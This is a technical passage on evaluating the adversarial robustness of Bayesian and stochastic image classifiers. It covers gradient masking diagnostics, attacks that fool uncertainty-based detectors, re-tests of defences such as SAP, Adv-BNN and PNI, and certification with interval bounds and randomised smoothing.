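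FAB returns images very close to the decision boundary, so a slightly different draw can return them to the correct class. Croce and Hein report the average over five runs, and for each image they use the attack that did better on average. This prevents a single unlucky draw from counting as a successful attack. Software can change after its paper appears, so a report should give the version and list the attacks that ran.

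They applied this version to nine combinations of defence and radius on CIFAR-10. In all nine, accuracy was lower than the original papers reported, and in seven it was lower by more than ten points. In the worst case, it fell from a reported 47.6% to 9.9%. PGD with cross-entropy was the best single attack, closely followed by the DLR version. Square Attack was very weak, consistent with the 2019 warning. On one randomised ensemble, accuracy was 78.6% under Square Attack and 48.8% under cross-entropy PGD.

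AutoAttack needs some adjustment for a BNN. It averages 20 gradients, so if each call to the model draws one set of weights, it follows the gradient of the average loss. The evaluator can instead make each call return the logarithm of the mean probabilities over 20 new draws, and set the number of averaged gradients to one. The cross-entropy version then attacks the loss of the averaged prediction. Either way, the two PGD attacks need about 4,000 network gradients per image.

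Noise can also interfere with the automatic step size. The algorithm halves the step if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, and noise can make a useful step look like a failure. The "best image so far" may also have scored highest only because of the weights sampled for it. Using more weight samples per call reduces both problems. If AutoAttack still does worse than plain PGD with the same number of gradients, the step size is a likely reason.

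FGSM has only a small role in these tests. Carlini and colleagues point out that its inventors never meant it to be a strong test, and that some forms of adversarial training defeat it by masking the gradient near each image. It is still useful as a quick baseline that stronger attacks should beat.

### From results to causes

The table lists the most common patterns. Several can appear together, and it is usually best to deal with those nearer the top first.

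| Pattern of results | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The attack fails on an ordinary deterministic network | Fault in the attack code | Correct it before testing the BNN |
| Most gradient entries are exactly zero | Saturated logits, or an operation with no useful derivative | Rescale the logits or use a margin loss; replace the operation in the backward pass |
| PGD accuracy stays well above guessing at a radius of 0.5 | Masking or a fault in the code | Attack one fixed weight sample |
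| Random noise breaks images that FGSM and PGD miss | Masking | Compare single-precision and double-precision gradients; try random starts |
| FGSM breaks more images than PGD | Poor step size, or masking | Plot the loss at each step; try steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε |
| The loss rises on the attack samples but hardly at all on new ones | Too few weight samples | Double the number of attack samples until the result settles |
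| A small step gives the predicted gain, but the full FGSM step does not | Curved loss | Use PGD and ignore the FGSM figure |
| PGD breaks many more images than FGSM, and other attacks add little | Curved loss or sampling noise; no sign of masking | Report the PGD result |
| Random starts lower accuracy sharply | Misleading gradient at the original image | Use at least ten starts and add transferred examples |
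| Single weight samples are easy to break, but the BNN is not | Too few weight samples, or a real benefit from averaging | Increase the attack samples and see whether the benefit remains |
| Transferred examples or a gradient-free search beat PGD by a wide margin | Masking | Examine those images and restart PGD from the successful perturbations |
| Every attack fails at the stated radius, and all succeed at a larger one | Possible robustness at the stated radius | Report the accuracy as an upper bound, with all attack settings |

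## Attacks on models that reject uncertain inputs

Some claims for stochastic networks are about detecting attacks rather than classifying the altered images correctly. Even if an attack changes the predicted class, the system can reject the image and pass it to a person when predictions differ between posterior weight samples. To beat such a system, the attacker needs an image that the network misclassifies with low uncertainty.

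### Total, data and model uncertainty

Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability over the classes:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k .$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability. With natural logarithms and two classes, it peaks at 0.69 when both have probability 0.5. A BNN's total uncertainty is the entropy of its mean prediction, written here as p̄, and it splits into two parts:

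$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_s H(p_s) + I .$$

The first part, data uncertainty, is the average entropy of the sampled networks' individual predictions. It is high when each network spreads its probability over several classes. The remainder I is the model uncertainty, or the mutual information between the label and the weights. It is high when each network makes a confident prediction but the predictions differ.

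The table works this out for two posterior samples and two classes. Columns A and B give each sample's probability for the true class.

| Image | A | B | Mean | Total | Data | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, both right | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Ambiguous | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Altered, samples disagree | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
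| Altered, both wrong | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

The BNN misclassifies both altered images. A detector would catch the one on which the samples disagree, but the other has exactly the same uncertainty as the clean image. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) points out that model uncertainty cannot exceed total uncertainty, so the samples must agree when the mean prediction is confident. If the mean gives one class a probability of 0.99, neither kind of uncertainty can exceed 0.056.

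There is no settled choice of uncertainty measure. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) derives nine and finds that the best one depends on the task. In its tests on adversarial images, measures of model uncertainty did worse than total uncertainty against FGSM but best against PGD. A detector's ranking can therefore depend on which attack the evaluator used.

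### Why FGSM on the label is a weak test

An attack changes the predicted label when the mean probability of the true class falls below that of another class. With two classes, this happens at 0.5, where total uncertainty is highest. Suppose a clean image has a mean probability of 0.95 and one FGSM step lowers it to 0.45. Total uncertainty rises from 0.20 to 0.69, so the detector rejects the misclassified image. PGD takes further steps that increase the loss. If these lower the probability to 0.05, uncertainty returns to 0.20 and the detector accepts the image, so testing only with FGSM would overstate how well the detector works.

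Aiming FGSM at the uncertainty as well does not help in this case. With two classes and a mean probability p for the true class, the gradient of the total uncertainty is

$$\nabla H = \log\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)\nabla p .$$

While the network still classifies the input correctly, p is above 0.5 and the logarithm is negative, so lowering the uncertainty means raising p. Changing the label means lowering p, which requires the opposite change at every pixel. Once p is below 0.5, lowering it further also lowers the uncertainty. An attacker should therefore change the label first and lower the uncertainty afterwards, which takes more than one step.

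With more classes, even a strong attack on the label can leave the uncertainty high. If the true class has a probability of 0.01 and each of the other nine has 0.11, the cross-entropy loss is large but the prediction is almost as uncertain as it can be.

### Early evidence for detection

In *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae attacked four kinds of BNN on MNIST, including one that used Monte Carlo dropout. They ran FGSM on the loss of the average, with 100 attack samples. As the radius grew, accuracy fell quickly, while total uncertainty, model uncertainty and the share of samples whose prediction differed from the majority class rose.

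The uncertainty rose similarly when they added Gaussian noise, which they took as a sign that BNNs treat adversarial images as lying far from the training data. They concluded that a detector could be based on uncertainty, but they did not build one or test any attack that tried to keep the uncertainty low. Some of the networks were highly confident about images of pure noise, which are further from the training data than any adversarial digit.

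Smith and Gal moved to a more realistic task, photographs of cats and dogs. They took a large pretrained network, added dropout near its output and made 20 passes per image. The detector had to separate adversarial images from a mixture of clean and noisy ones. They scored it by the AUC, which is the probability that a random adversarial image has higher uncertainty than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance. The attacks were a fast gradient step and two iterative methods, one of them with momentum. These are the results at a radius of 10 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255:

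| Attack | Label changed | AUC, total uncertainty | AUC, model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | 55% | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Basic iterative | 92% | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Momentum iterative | 91% | 0.05 | 0.66 |

Only model uncertainty gave a useful AUC, and only against the iterative attacks. An AUC of 0.05 means that the adversarial image had lower total uncertainty than the ordinary image in 95% of pairs, although the attacks were designed only to change the label. Smith and Gal did not present dropout as a convincing defence. They thought it underestimated uncertainty, and they found regions where a dropout network confidently classified meaningless images as digits.

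Feng and colleagues later found other faults in the code for this experiment, besides a double softmax. Batch normalisation was in training mode, and the code evaluated clean, noisy and adversarial images in separate batches, so the batch statistics could help the detector tell the groups apart. The code also clipped the noisy images to the range 0 to 1, although their pixels ran from 0 to 255. This erased most of their content, made them nearly identical, and gave them very low model uncertainty.

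The clipping fault could explain the whole result. Suppose half of the ordinary images were noisy and every noisy image had lower model uncertainty than every adversarial image. The AUC on the noisy half would then be 1, so an overall AUC of 0.70 would imply an AUC of 0.40 on the clean half, which is worse than chance.

After correcting the code, Feng and colleagues found that detection was no better than random and that model uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty. They did not publish corrected AUCs, so the size of the change is unknown. A 40-step PGD attack made the detector reject more clean images than adversarial ones, but the attack's gradients were shrinking. They then attacked the network with dropout switched off and, starting from the result, took 40 steps that lowered the full BNN's uncertainty. This attack reduced accuracy to 2% and fooled the detector.

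Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, reported that even untuned uncertainty thresholds on Gaussian process models rejected adversarial examples in many settings. In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) looked for the smallest perturbation that gave the wrong class a confidence above 0.95 without making the classifier more uncertain than it was on the original input. They attacked a Gaussian process classifier because a BNN's uncertainty changes too abruptly to optimise easily.

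The attack succeeded on every example, although the confidence often stopped just short of the target, at about 0.948. When Grosse and colleagues gave the same images to a BNN, it misclassified many of them with high confidence and low uncertainty. By contrast, the BNN was usually uncertain about the transferred Carlini–Wagner examples it misclassified. The tasks were small, each with two classes and a Gaussian process trained on 750 examples, but the results show that an attack does not have to raise uncertainty.

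### First the label, then the uncertainty

Feng and colleagues' attack on BNNs, PGD+, has the same two goals. It runs 40 PGD steps to push the prediction away from the label, then 40 more to lower the total uncertainty, and keeps the image within ε of the original throughout. It uses the BNN's own prediction as the label, so the attacker doesn't need to know the true class. In their trials, PGD+ was stronger than both 80 steps against the label alone and an attack that optimized a weighted sum of the two goals.

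The test used equal numbers of clean and attacked images. Selective accuracy is the system's accuracy on the images that remain after it rejects a given share, starting with the most uncertain. Average selective accuracy is its mean over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If the network gets every clean image right and every attacked image wrong, the reported range of this average is from 12.5%, for a detector that rejects all the clean images first, to 87.5%, for one that rejects all the attacked images first.

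These limits assume that selective accuracy changes in a straight line as the rejection rate rises to 50%, but it follows a curve. After a perfect detector has rejected 25% of the images, 50 of the remaining 75 are correct, which is 67% and not 75%. If c is the share of all the images that the network classifies correctly, the exact limits are

$$\text{lowest} = c + (1-c)\log(1-c), \qquad \text{highest} = c\,(1 - \log c),$$

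and a detector that rejects at random scores c. For c = 0.5, the range is about 15.3% to 84.7%.

Several reported values exceed both maximums. The benchmark results for unattacked images are close to 100% because nearly all of those images are classified correctly, whatever the detector does. Some FGSM results are also above 87.5% because many images are still classified correctly after the attack, which raises c. The table compares the measured values for FGSM on MNIST with the limits calculated from the accuracies in the earlier comparison of FGSM and PGD.

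| Method | FGSM, random detector | FGSM, perfect detector | FGSM, measured | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 60.4% | 90.8% | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| Dropout | 54.8% | 87.8% | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| Variational, weight space | 50.9% | 85.3% | 75.0% | 35.3% | 20.3% |
| Variational, function space | 70.6% | 95.2% | 88.5% | 38.8% | 17.5% |

A random detector would score about 50%. All four detectors score well above that against FGSM, but three fall well below it against PGD, which means they reject clean images before adversarial ones. PGD caused this even though it did not target uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, the detectors scored between 77% and 85% under FGSM and between 20% and 23% under PGD. An evaluator who ran only FGSM would have recommended detectors that do worse than chance against a slightly stronger attack.

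On MNIST, the HMC network stays above 60% under both PGD and PGD+, so Feng and colleagues' claim that all methods fail is too strong for this case. On Fashion-MNIST, the HMC detector falls to 41.3% under PGD+, which is below chance but well above the 24% to 29% of the other methods. Better inference may make the uncertainty somewhat harder to manipulate, or the HMC network may need a stronger attack. PGD+ was slightly weaker than PGD on the MNIST dropout network, so an evaluator should run both and keep the misclassified result with the lower uncertainty.

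A related task is to reject images that belong to none of the classes, such as a picture of a shoe given to a digit classifier. The attacker only needs to lower the uncertainty, since there is no label to change. On the MNIST networks, PGD cut average selective accuracy from about 84% to between 15% and 20% for three methods, and to 47% for HMC.

Feng and colleagues write that FGSM was again too weak to reverse the detector, but their table has exceptions. For the function-space network trained on Fashion-MNIST, FGSM lowered the score from 76.8% to 28.9%, below the roughly 46% that random rejection would give. A single step can evidently reverse the detector when it targets the uncertainty directly.

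### Attacks on uncertainty since 2025

An attacker may also want to raise uncertainty, so that the system rejects good inputs and sends them to a person. The attack by Arce and colleagues can push a Bayesian model's uncertainty in either direction, depending on the chosen target distribution, for instance an even spread over all classes. In their experiment, a classifier trained on MNIST digits had clearly different uncertainty on digits than on notMNIST, a set of letter images. The attack almost removed this difference at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, and raising the uncertainty was easier than lowering it.

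*Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) seems to disagree, since it found overconfidence easier to cause than underconfidence. But it studied an ordinary network and compared confidence with accuracy. By that measure, a standard attack on the label makes a network overconfident just by making it wrong, even if its confidence does not rise.

Other attackers act before the system receives any input. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) deletes or duplicates training examples to widen or narrow the posterior of a chosen parameter. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), the attacker is the model's owner, who lowers the model's confidence on selected inputs. The predicted labels stay correct, so an audit that checks only accuracy would miss the attack.

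Weak tests of uncertainty still appear in recent work. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) reports that image classifiers trained by reinforcement learning keep a higher entropy under attack than conventionally trained ones, even when they are wrong, and attributes this to small gradients whose direction keeps changing. These networks are not stochastic, but the same caution applies, because an attack that makes little progress tends to leave its images near the decision boundary, where entropy is high.

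*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) states that evidence for a detector requires both a standard attack and an adaptive one, designed with knowledge of the detector. For a BNN, the adaptive attack should start from an image the network already misclassifies and lower the uncertainty measure that the detector uses. The evaluator should report how many misclassified images pass when tested with new weight samples at the threshold the system will use.

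## Robustness claims for randomised and adversarially trained networks

Randomness can make a network harder to fool, or it can just make its gradients noisier. If it only adds noise, the benefit disappears once the attacker averages gradients over enough random draws, so published defences need re-testing with averaged gradients. Re-testing requires a faithful copy of the defence and a fair comparison with a network that has no randomness.

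### Stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, proposed a method (SAP) that randomly switches off units in a network after training. In each layer, it makes r random draws with replacement, picking unit j with a probability p_j proportional to the size of its activation h_j. Any unit it never picks is set to zero. It divides the others by their chance of being picked at least once:

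$$\hat h_j = \frac{h_j}{q_j}, \qquad q_j = 1-(1-p_j)^r .$$

The division keeps each unit's expected output equal to h_j. The system then averages its output over many passes.

On CIFAR-10, stochastic activation pruning (SAP) lowered clean accuracy from 89.8% to 83.3%. A four-step attack that changed each pixel by up to 4 on the 0–255 scale (a radius of about 0.016) reduced the unpruned network's accuracy to 31.0%. The same attack on the pruned network, averaging ten gradients per step, reduced its accuracy only to 76.7%. But adversarial examples computed on the unpruned network reduced the pruned network's accuracy to 50.8%. Dhillon and colleagues attributed this to noise in SAP's gradients. It is also a standard sign of gradient masking, because the attack computed without the defence was much more effective than the one computed against it.

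Athalye and colleagues then attacked SAP with ten averaged gradients per step. They also had to fix a numerical fault, because dividing by near-zero values of q_j made the gradients explode. They reported 9% accuracy at a radius of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031.

The obfuscated gradients attack on stochastic activation pruning (SAP) targeted a weakened copy of the defence. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, explain that the copy classified each image with one pass instead of averaging over several. It needed twice as many draws per layer as SAP prescribes to keep clean accuracy near 83%. Doubling the draws cuts the chance that a unit of average activation is switched off from 37% to 14%.

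On the correct version, the averaged attack produced its chosen wrong class less than half the time at a radius of 0.031, even after more than 10,000 steps, while examples made on the unpruned network did so 70% of the time. Dhillon and Carlini therefore ran the forward pass with pruning but computed the gradient without it, which reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

| Version of SAP | Attack | Radius | Accuracy |
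|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Four steps, ten averaged gradients each | 0.016 | 76.7% |
| Original | Transferred from the unpruned network | 0.016 | 50.8% |
| Weakened copy | Many steps, ten averaged gradients each | 0.015 | 9% |
| Weakened copy | Many steps, ten averaged gradients each | 0.031 | 0% |
| Corrected copy | Pruning left out of the backward pass | 0.031 | 0.1% |

The erratum attributes part of the failure to gradient masking. The mathematics suggests a more specific reason. EOT moves the gradient inside the expectation, which is valid only if the distribution of the randomness does not depend on the input. In SAP it does, because changing a pixel changes the activations and therefore the chance of keeping each unit. If m is the pattern of kept units, the exact gradient is

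$$\nabla_x \sum_m P(m\mid x)\, f(x,m) = \sum_m P(m\mid x)\,\nabla_x f(x,m) + \sum_m f(x,m)\,\nabla_x P(m\mid x).$$

Backpropagation through sampled networks estimates only the first sum on the right, however many samples the attacker averages.

If we ignore a unit's small effect on the other units' probabilities, its expected output is h_j, so the exact slope is 1. If the code differentiates through q_j, the mean computed slope for a unit of average size is only 0.42. Doubling the number of draws raises this to 0.69, which may help explain why averaging worked on the weakened copy. For a unit a tenth of the average size, the mean slope is 0.05 at the prescribed number of draws. If the code treats q_j as a constant, the mean slope is correct, but the slope is 1/q_j whenever a unit is kept. This is more than 10 for the small unit and makes the gradient very noisy. Leaving pruning out of the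 backward pass gives a slope of exactly 1.

A BNN's posterior does not change with the image, so averaging over its weight samples doesn't have this problem. An evaluator should still check for it whenever a defence chooses its noise according to the input.

### Adv-BNN

Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, combined a BNN with adversarial training. They used variational inference with an independent bell curve for each weight. Writing q for this distribution over the weights and p(w) for the prior, the objective is

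$$\max_{q}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\log p(y\mid x',w)\Big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big).$$

The inner minimum is the attack, a search for the allowed image x′ with the highest average loss. The Kullback–Leibler term keeps q close to the prior, and Liu and colleagues sometimes scaled it down to preserve accuracy. For each batch of training images, they took ten PGD steps, drawing new weights at every step, then drew weights again and updated the means and widths.

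Their tests used 20 PGD steps, also with one draw per step. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Radius | 0 | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.055 | 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 80.3% | 58.3% | 31.1% | 15.5% | 10.3% |
| Adv-BNN | 79.7% | 68.7% | 45.4% | 26.9% | 18.6% |

The paper's main claim was the 14.3-point difference at 0.035. Liu and colleagues said a BNN without adversarial training gave no protection, so they credited the gain to combining the two.

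They expected the noise from single draws to cancel over many steps, and found that accuracy did not change when they increased the number of steps to 1,000. But accuracy can stop falling even if the attack is still weak. With a fixed step size, each pixel's random walk settles into a steady distribution, after which new steps replace the old noise instead of averaging it away.

In *Comment on Adv-BNN*, Zimmermann (2019) replaced the single gradient at each attack step with an average over several weight draws. He used the released models for STL-10, a set of 96 × 96 photographs, with 150 attack steps and 40 prediction samples. He also tuned the adversarial training of the deterministic baseline. Deterministic networks have the same accuracy under both attacks in the table because their weights are fixed, so averaging does not change the gradient.

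| Network | Clean | 0.035, one draw | 0.035, averaged | 0.07, one draw | 0.07, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, from Liu and colleagues | 63.2% | 27.4% | 27.4% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Deterministic, tuned by Zimmermann | 53.9% | 30.6% | 30.6% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN trained on averaged attacks | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

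At a perturbation size of 0.035, Adv-BNN originally led the baseline by 10.2 points. The averaged attack reduced this lead by 7.3 points and a better-tuned baseline reduced it by another 3.2, leaving Adv-BNN 0.3 points behind. At 0.07, the same two changes turned a 14.1-point lead into a 2.2-point deficit. Most of the claimed benefit therefore came from the weak attack, but a substantial part came from the poorly tuned baseline.

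Adv-BNN has a clean accuracy six points higher than the tuned baseline, with nearly the same robust accuracy at 0.035. This could be a real advantage or a result of tuning, since adversarial training often trades clean accuracy for robustness, and the original baseline had the highest clean accuracy of all. Telling which would require comparing several networks of each kind at different points along that trade-off.

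Training Adv-BNN on averaged attacks put it 0.6 points ahead of the tuned baseline at a perturbation size of 0.035 and 2.6 points ahead at 0.07, with about the same clean accuracy. With 8,000 test images, sampling error alone could easily produce the 0.6-point difference. The larger difference is probably not sampling error, but it comes from one network of each kind, and Zimmermann thought his choice of training settings might explain the small advantage.

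Zimmermann couldn't test CIFAR-10 because of problems with the published code, so his comment doesn't directly refute the 14-point claim. But it makes the claim hard to believe, because the same method lost its whole advantage on STL-10. The comment includes no reply from Liu and colleagues and doesn't give the number of weight samples per attack step. The attack averages loss gradients, and attacking the loss of the average prediction instead might lower Adv-BNN's accuracy further.

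### Comparing with a deterministic network

To measure how much randomness adds to robustness, an evaluator needs a deterministic network with the same architecture and training data. Both networks should train adversarially against the same radius, for the same number of steps and with the same tuning effort. The evaluator then attacks the stochastic network using gradients averaged over enough weight samples, and compares the two networks' robust accuracy at similar clean accuracy.

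Matching the training attack between deterministic and stochastic networks is difficult because one gradient per step is exact for a deterministic network but noisy for a stochastic one. The noise weakens the stochastic network's adversarial training examples, so the network may end up with higher clean accuracy and lower robustness. Adv-BNN fits this pattern, since training on averaged attacks lowered its clean accuracy by 6.7 points and raised its robust accuracy at 0.07 by 4.8 points.

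Another useful test is to switch off the stochastic network's noise at test time. If robust accuracy stays the same, the random draws are not helping, so any advantage over the deterministic network must come from the effect of noise on training. The system could then save computation by predicting with a single pass.

Dhillon and colleagues found that adding stochastic activation pruning (SAP) to an adversarially trained network raised accuracy by 7.8 points at a radius of 16 on the 0–255 scale and by 7.9 points at 32. However, they tested it with one-step FGSM using averaged gradients, and the erratum later showed that an attack using a different gradient defeats SAP on an ordinary network.

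More recent experiments don't always include a deterministic network as a control. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* compares its own training methods with standard adversarial training and with an undefended network, but all the networks are BNNs. The comparison can therefore show which training method works best for a BNN, but not whether being Bayesian helps. The attacks are better chosen than in most earlier work, since they include a version of PGD+ with 25 steps against the label and 25 on the entropy.

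### Parametric noise injection

Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, let adversarial training choose how much noise to add to the weights or activations. Their method (PNI) changes an entry v to

$$\tilde v = v + \alpha\,\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),$$

where σ is the standard deviation of all the entries in that group and α is a learned noise level. They reported better robustness against several white-box and black-box attacks.

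Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, compared PNI with the right control, the same network adversarially trained without noise. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs. Each attack used five random starts, and the averaged versions took the mean of 25 gradients at each step. The table shows results at a radius of 4/255 for noise in the weights, with one α per layer or one per weight.

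| Network | Clean | FGSM | FGSM, averaged | PGD | PGD, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 78.1% | 61.7% | – | 50.9% | – |
| Noise level set per layer | 82.0% | 71.2% | 60.6% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| Noise level set per weight | 79.8% | 72.4% | 62.9% | 63.4% | 48.0% |

PNI seems to add about 10 points of accuracy under PGD when the attack uses one random draw per step. Both noisy networks do worse than the network without noise when the attack averages over several draws. Popovic and colleagues trained 16 noisy networks in all, including six based on DeiT-S, a small image transformer. Under averaged PGD, each was about 1 to 8 points less accurate than its control.

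Seven of the 16 networks still beat their controls under averaged FGSM, including all six transformers. The transformer attacks used only five gradients per step, so sampling noise may have contributed. But averaged PGD, also with five gradients per step, put all six transformers below their controls, a weakness that averaged FGSM had not revealed.

The noisy networks also have higher clean accuracy than their controls. We would expect this if the noise weakened the adversarial examples they trained on, but Popovic and colleagues did not test that explanation by training on averaged gradients. They noted that PNI had passed all five of the usual checks for masked gradients, and recommended adding an averaged attack to those checks.

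### Weight-covariance alignment

Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2020), in *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, proposed a defence (WCA) that needs no adversarial training. It adds Gaussian noise just before the network's last layer. With two classes, the score is

$$h(x) = w^{\top}\big(f(x)+z\big)+b, \qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\Sigma),$$

where f computes the features and w holds the last layer's weights. Training rewards noise that varies most along w, using a full covariance matrix Σ so that noise in different features can be correlated.

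They justified this with a theorem. Suppose that no allowed perturbation can change the *noiseless* score by more than Δ. Then an attack can raise the probability of misclassification by at most

$$\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2\pi\, w^{\top}\Sigma w}} .$$

The denominator grows with the noise in the score, so more noise gives a smaller bound, but not necessarily fewer errors. Suppose the true class has a noiseless lead of 2, an attack can reduce it to 1, and the noise in the score has a standard deviation of 4. The theorem limits the rise in the error rate to 10 percentage points, and the actual rise is about 9, from 31% to 40%. Without noise, the network would be right both before and after the attack.

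The theorem also describes a single noisy prediction. If a two-class system averages over many draws, the symmetric noise cancels and the system predicts the class given by the noiseless score. Last-layer noise can then improve robustness only through its effect on training.

In the original evaluation, Eustratiadis and colleagues averaged 50 gradients per step, after seeing the attack's strength level off at about 40. PGD took ten steps of ε/10, so a pixel starting at its original value could reach the ε limit only if all ten steps went in the same direction.

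In *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022), Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, who had earlier developed WCA, present a stronger attack. They argue that some defences make the loss so uneven that the gradient at one point is a poor guide, even after averaging over the network's noise. At each step, their attack adds Gaussian noise to the current image to get 16 nearby images, computes gradients at all of them using 16 draws of the network's noise, and follows the average.

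With 100 steps on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this lowered WCA's accuracy from 58.6% to 37.6% and PNI's from 31.4% to 13.7%. The table gives ten-step results for each part of the attack.

| Defence | No averaging | 16 noise draws | 16 nearby images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WCA | 72.0% | 58.4% | 61.1% | 53.3% |
| PNI | 50.6% | 49.1% | 48.7% | 34.8% |

Combining both kinds of averaging works best, but it takes 256 gradients per step instead of 16. Some of the improvement may come from the extra gradients, because Eustratiadis and colleagues tried only up to 32 samples of either kind alone and so didn't compare the methods with equal computation. The nearby images clearly help in other cases, because the attack also lowered the accuracy of a defence with no randomness from 48.2% to 30.7%. That defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so its loss jumps when a different set of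 units takes over.

Under the attack, WCA is still fairly accurate for a network trained without adversarial examples. It is unclear whether the noise explains this, because the tables don't include a network trained the same way without noise.

### Training for diverse gradients

In *GradDiv*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2021) found that averaged attacks on a randomised network depend heavily on how its loss gradients are spread over different directions, and do worse when the gradients are more scattered. They therefore designed a training penalty that encourages this scatter.

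Gradients from different weight samples partly cancel when they point in different directions, so the penalty can make the mean gradient smaller as well as harder to estimate. Part of any improvement in robustness may therefore be real, but an evaluation that uses the same number of weight samples with and without the penalty will overstate the improvement.

### Interval bounds for Bayesian networks

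A certificate proves that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. One method, interval bound propagation, starts with the range of values the attacker can give each pixel, then computes the range of possible outputs layer by layer. If the true class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest, no allowed perturbation can cause a misclassification.

For BNNs, Wicker and colleagues extended the idea in 2020 by giving the weights ranges too. Take a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where a positive score means the correct class. Let the inputs be 0.5 and 0.2 with ε = 0.1, and suppose the weights have means of 2 and −1 and independent standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.1. Allowing each weight to vary by one standard deviation gives:

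| Term | Weight range | Input range | Range of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 to 2.2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.72 to 1.32 |
| 2 | −1.1 to −0.9 | 0.1 to 0.3 | −0.33 to −0.09 |
| Score | | | 0.39 to 1.23 |

The score is positive for every weight setting in this box and every allowed input. The box holds 0.68 × 0.68, or about 46%, of the posterior probability, so a network drawn from this posterior has at least a 46% chance of classifying the input correctly under *every* allowed perturbation. Adding the probabilities of other non-overlapping safe boxes raises the bound.

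This certifies individual networks, but a BNN usually averages their predictions. Suppose the safe boxes hold 80% of the posterior probability, and the interval bounds show that every network in them gives the true class a probability of at least 0.9. The mean probability of the true class is then at least 0.72 under any allowed attack, even if all the other networks give it zero, so the averaged prediction is certified too.

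Boxes of weights become impractical for large networks. With 100 independent weights, a box extending one standard deviation either side of each mean holds only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ of the probability. With 100,000 weights, a single box must extend about 4.9 standard deviations in each direction to hold 90% of the probability, and such wide ranges usually give useless bounds on the output. Covering the posterior with small boxes instead takes far too many.

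Fixing the weights of each sampled network avoids this problem. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues trained networks this way in their 2021 paper on certifiable BNNs. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) describes their method as sampling weights to get a set of ordinary networks and applying interval bounds to each one during training.

The same bounds can certify the averaged prediction. Let ℓ(w) be the interval lower bound on the probability that a network with sampled weights w assigns to the true class. The mean of ℓ(w) over the posterior is a lower bound on the mean prediction at every point the attacker can reach. If the system always predicts with the same stored networks, averaging their values of ℓ gives an exact guarantee. If it draws new weights, the evaluator can estimate the posterior mean of ℓ from a sample. With 1,000 independent networks, Hoeffding's inequality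 gives 95% confidence that the true mean is no more than 0.039 below the sample mean. A sample mean of 0.60 would therefore certify a mean probability of at least 0.56 at that confidence level.

An interval pass tracks two values per unit, so it takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary pass. In the example, each image needs about as much computation as 2,000 ordinary passes. Looseness is usually the more serious problem, because the ranges widen from layer to layer and the bound may fail to certify an image that is actually robust. Training with interval bounds keeps the ranges narrower but often lowers clean accuracy.

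Masked gradients cannot inflate a certificate of this kind, because the calculation uses no gradients of the loss and doesn't search for an adversarial example. A poor certification method understates robustness by certifying too few images, whereas a weak attack overstates it. Programming errors, or rounding that the code doesn't allow for, can still produce a false certificate, so it makes sense to attack certified images too. If an attack succeeds within the certified radius, the certificate is false, either because of such an error or, if the bound was estimated by sampling, because of the small failure rate its confidence level allows.

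### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, the defence mentioned earlier that takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, gives a certificate for networks that are too large for interval bounds. Suppose the network chooses class A with probability p when the noise has standard deviation σ on every pixel. Cohen and colleagues showed in 2019 that an attacker who moves the input a Euclidean distance R cannot reduce this probability below

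$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{R}{\sigma}\right).$$

The bound holds for any classifier, because the noise around the original input overlaps with the noise around the altered one. The worst case is a classifier with a flat decision boundary at right angles to the attack. Class A keeps more than half the votes as long as

$$R < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

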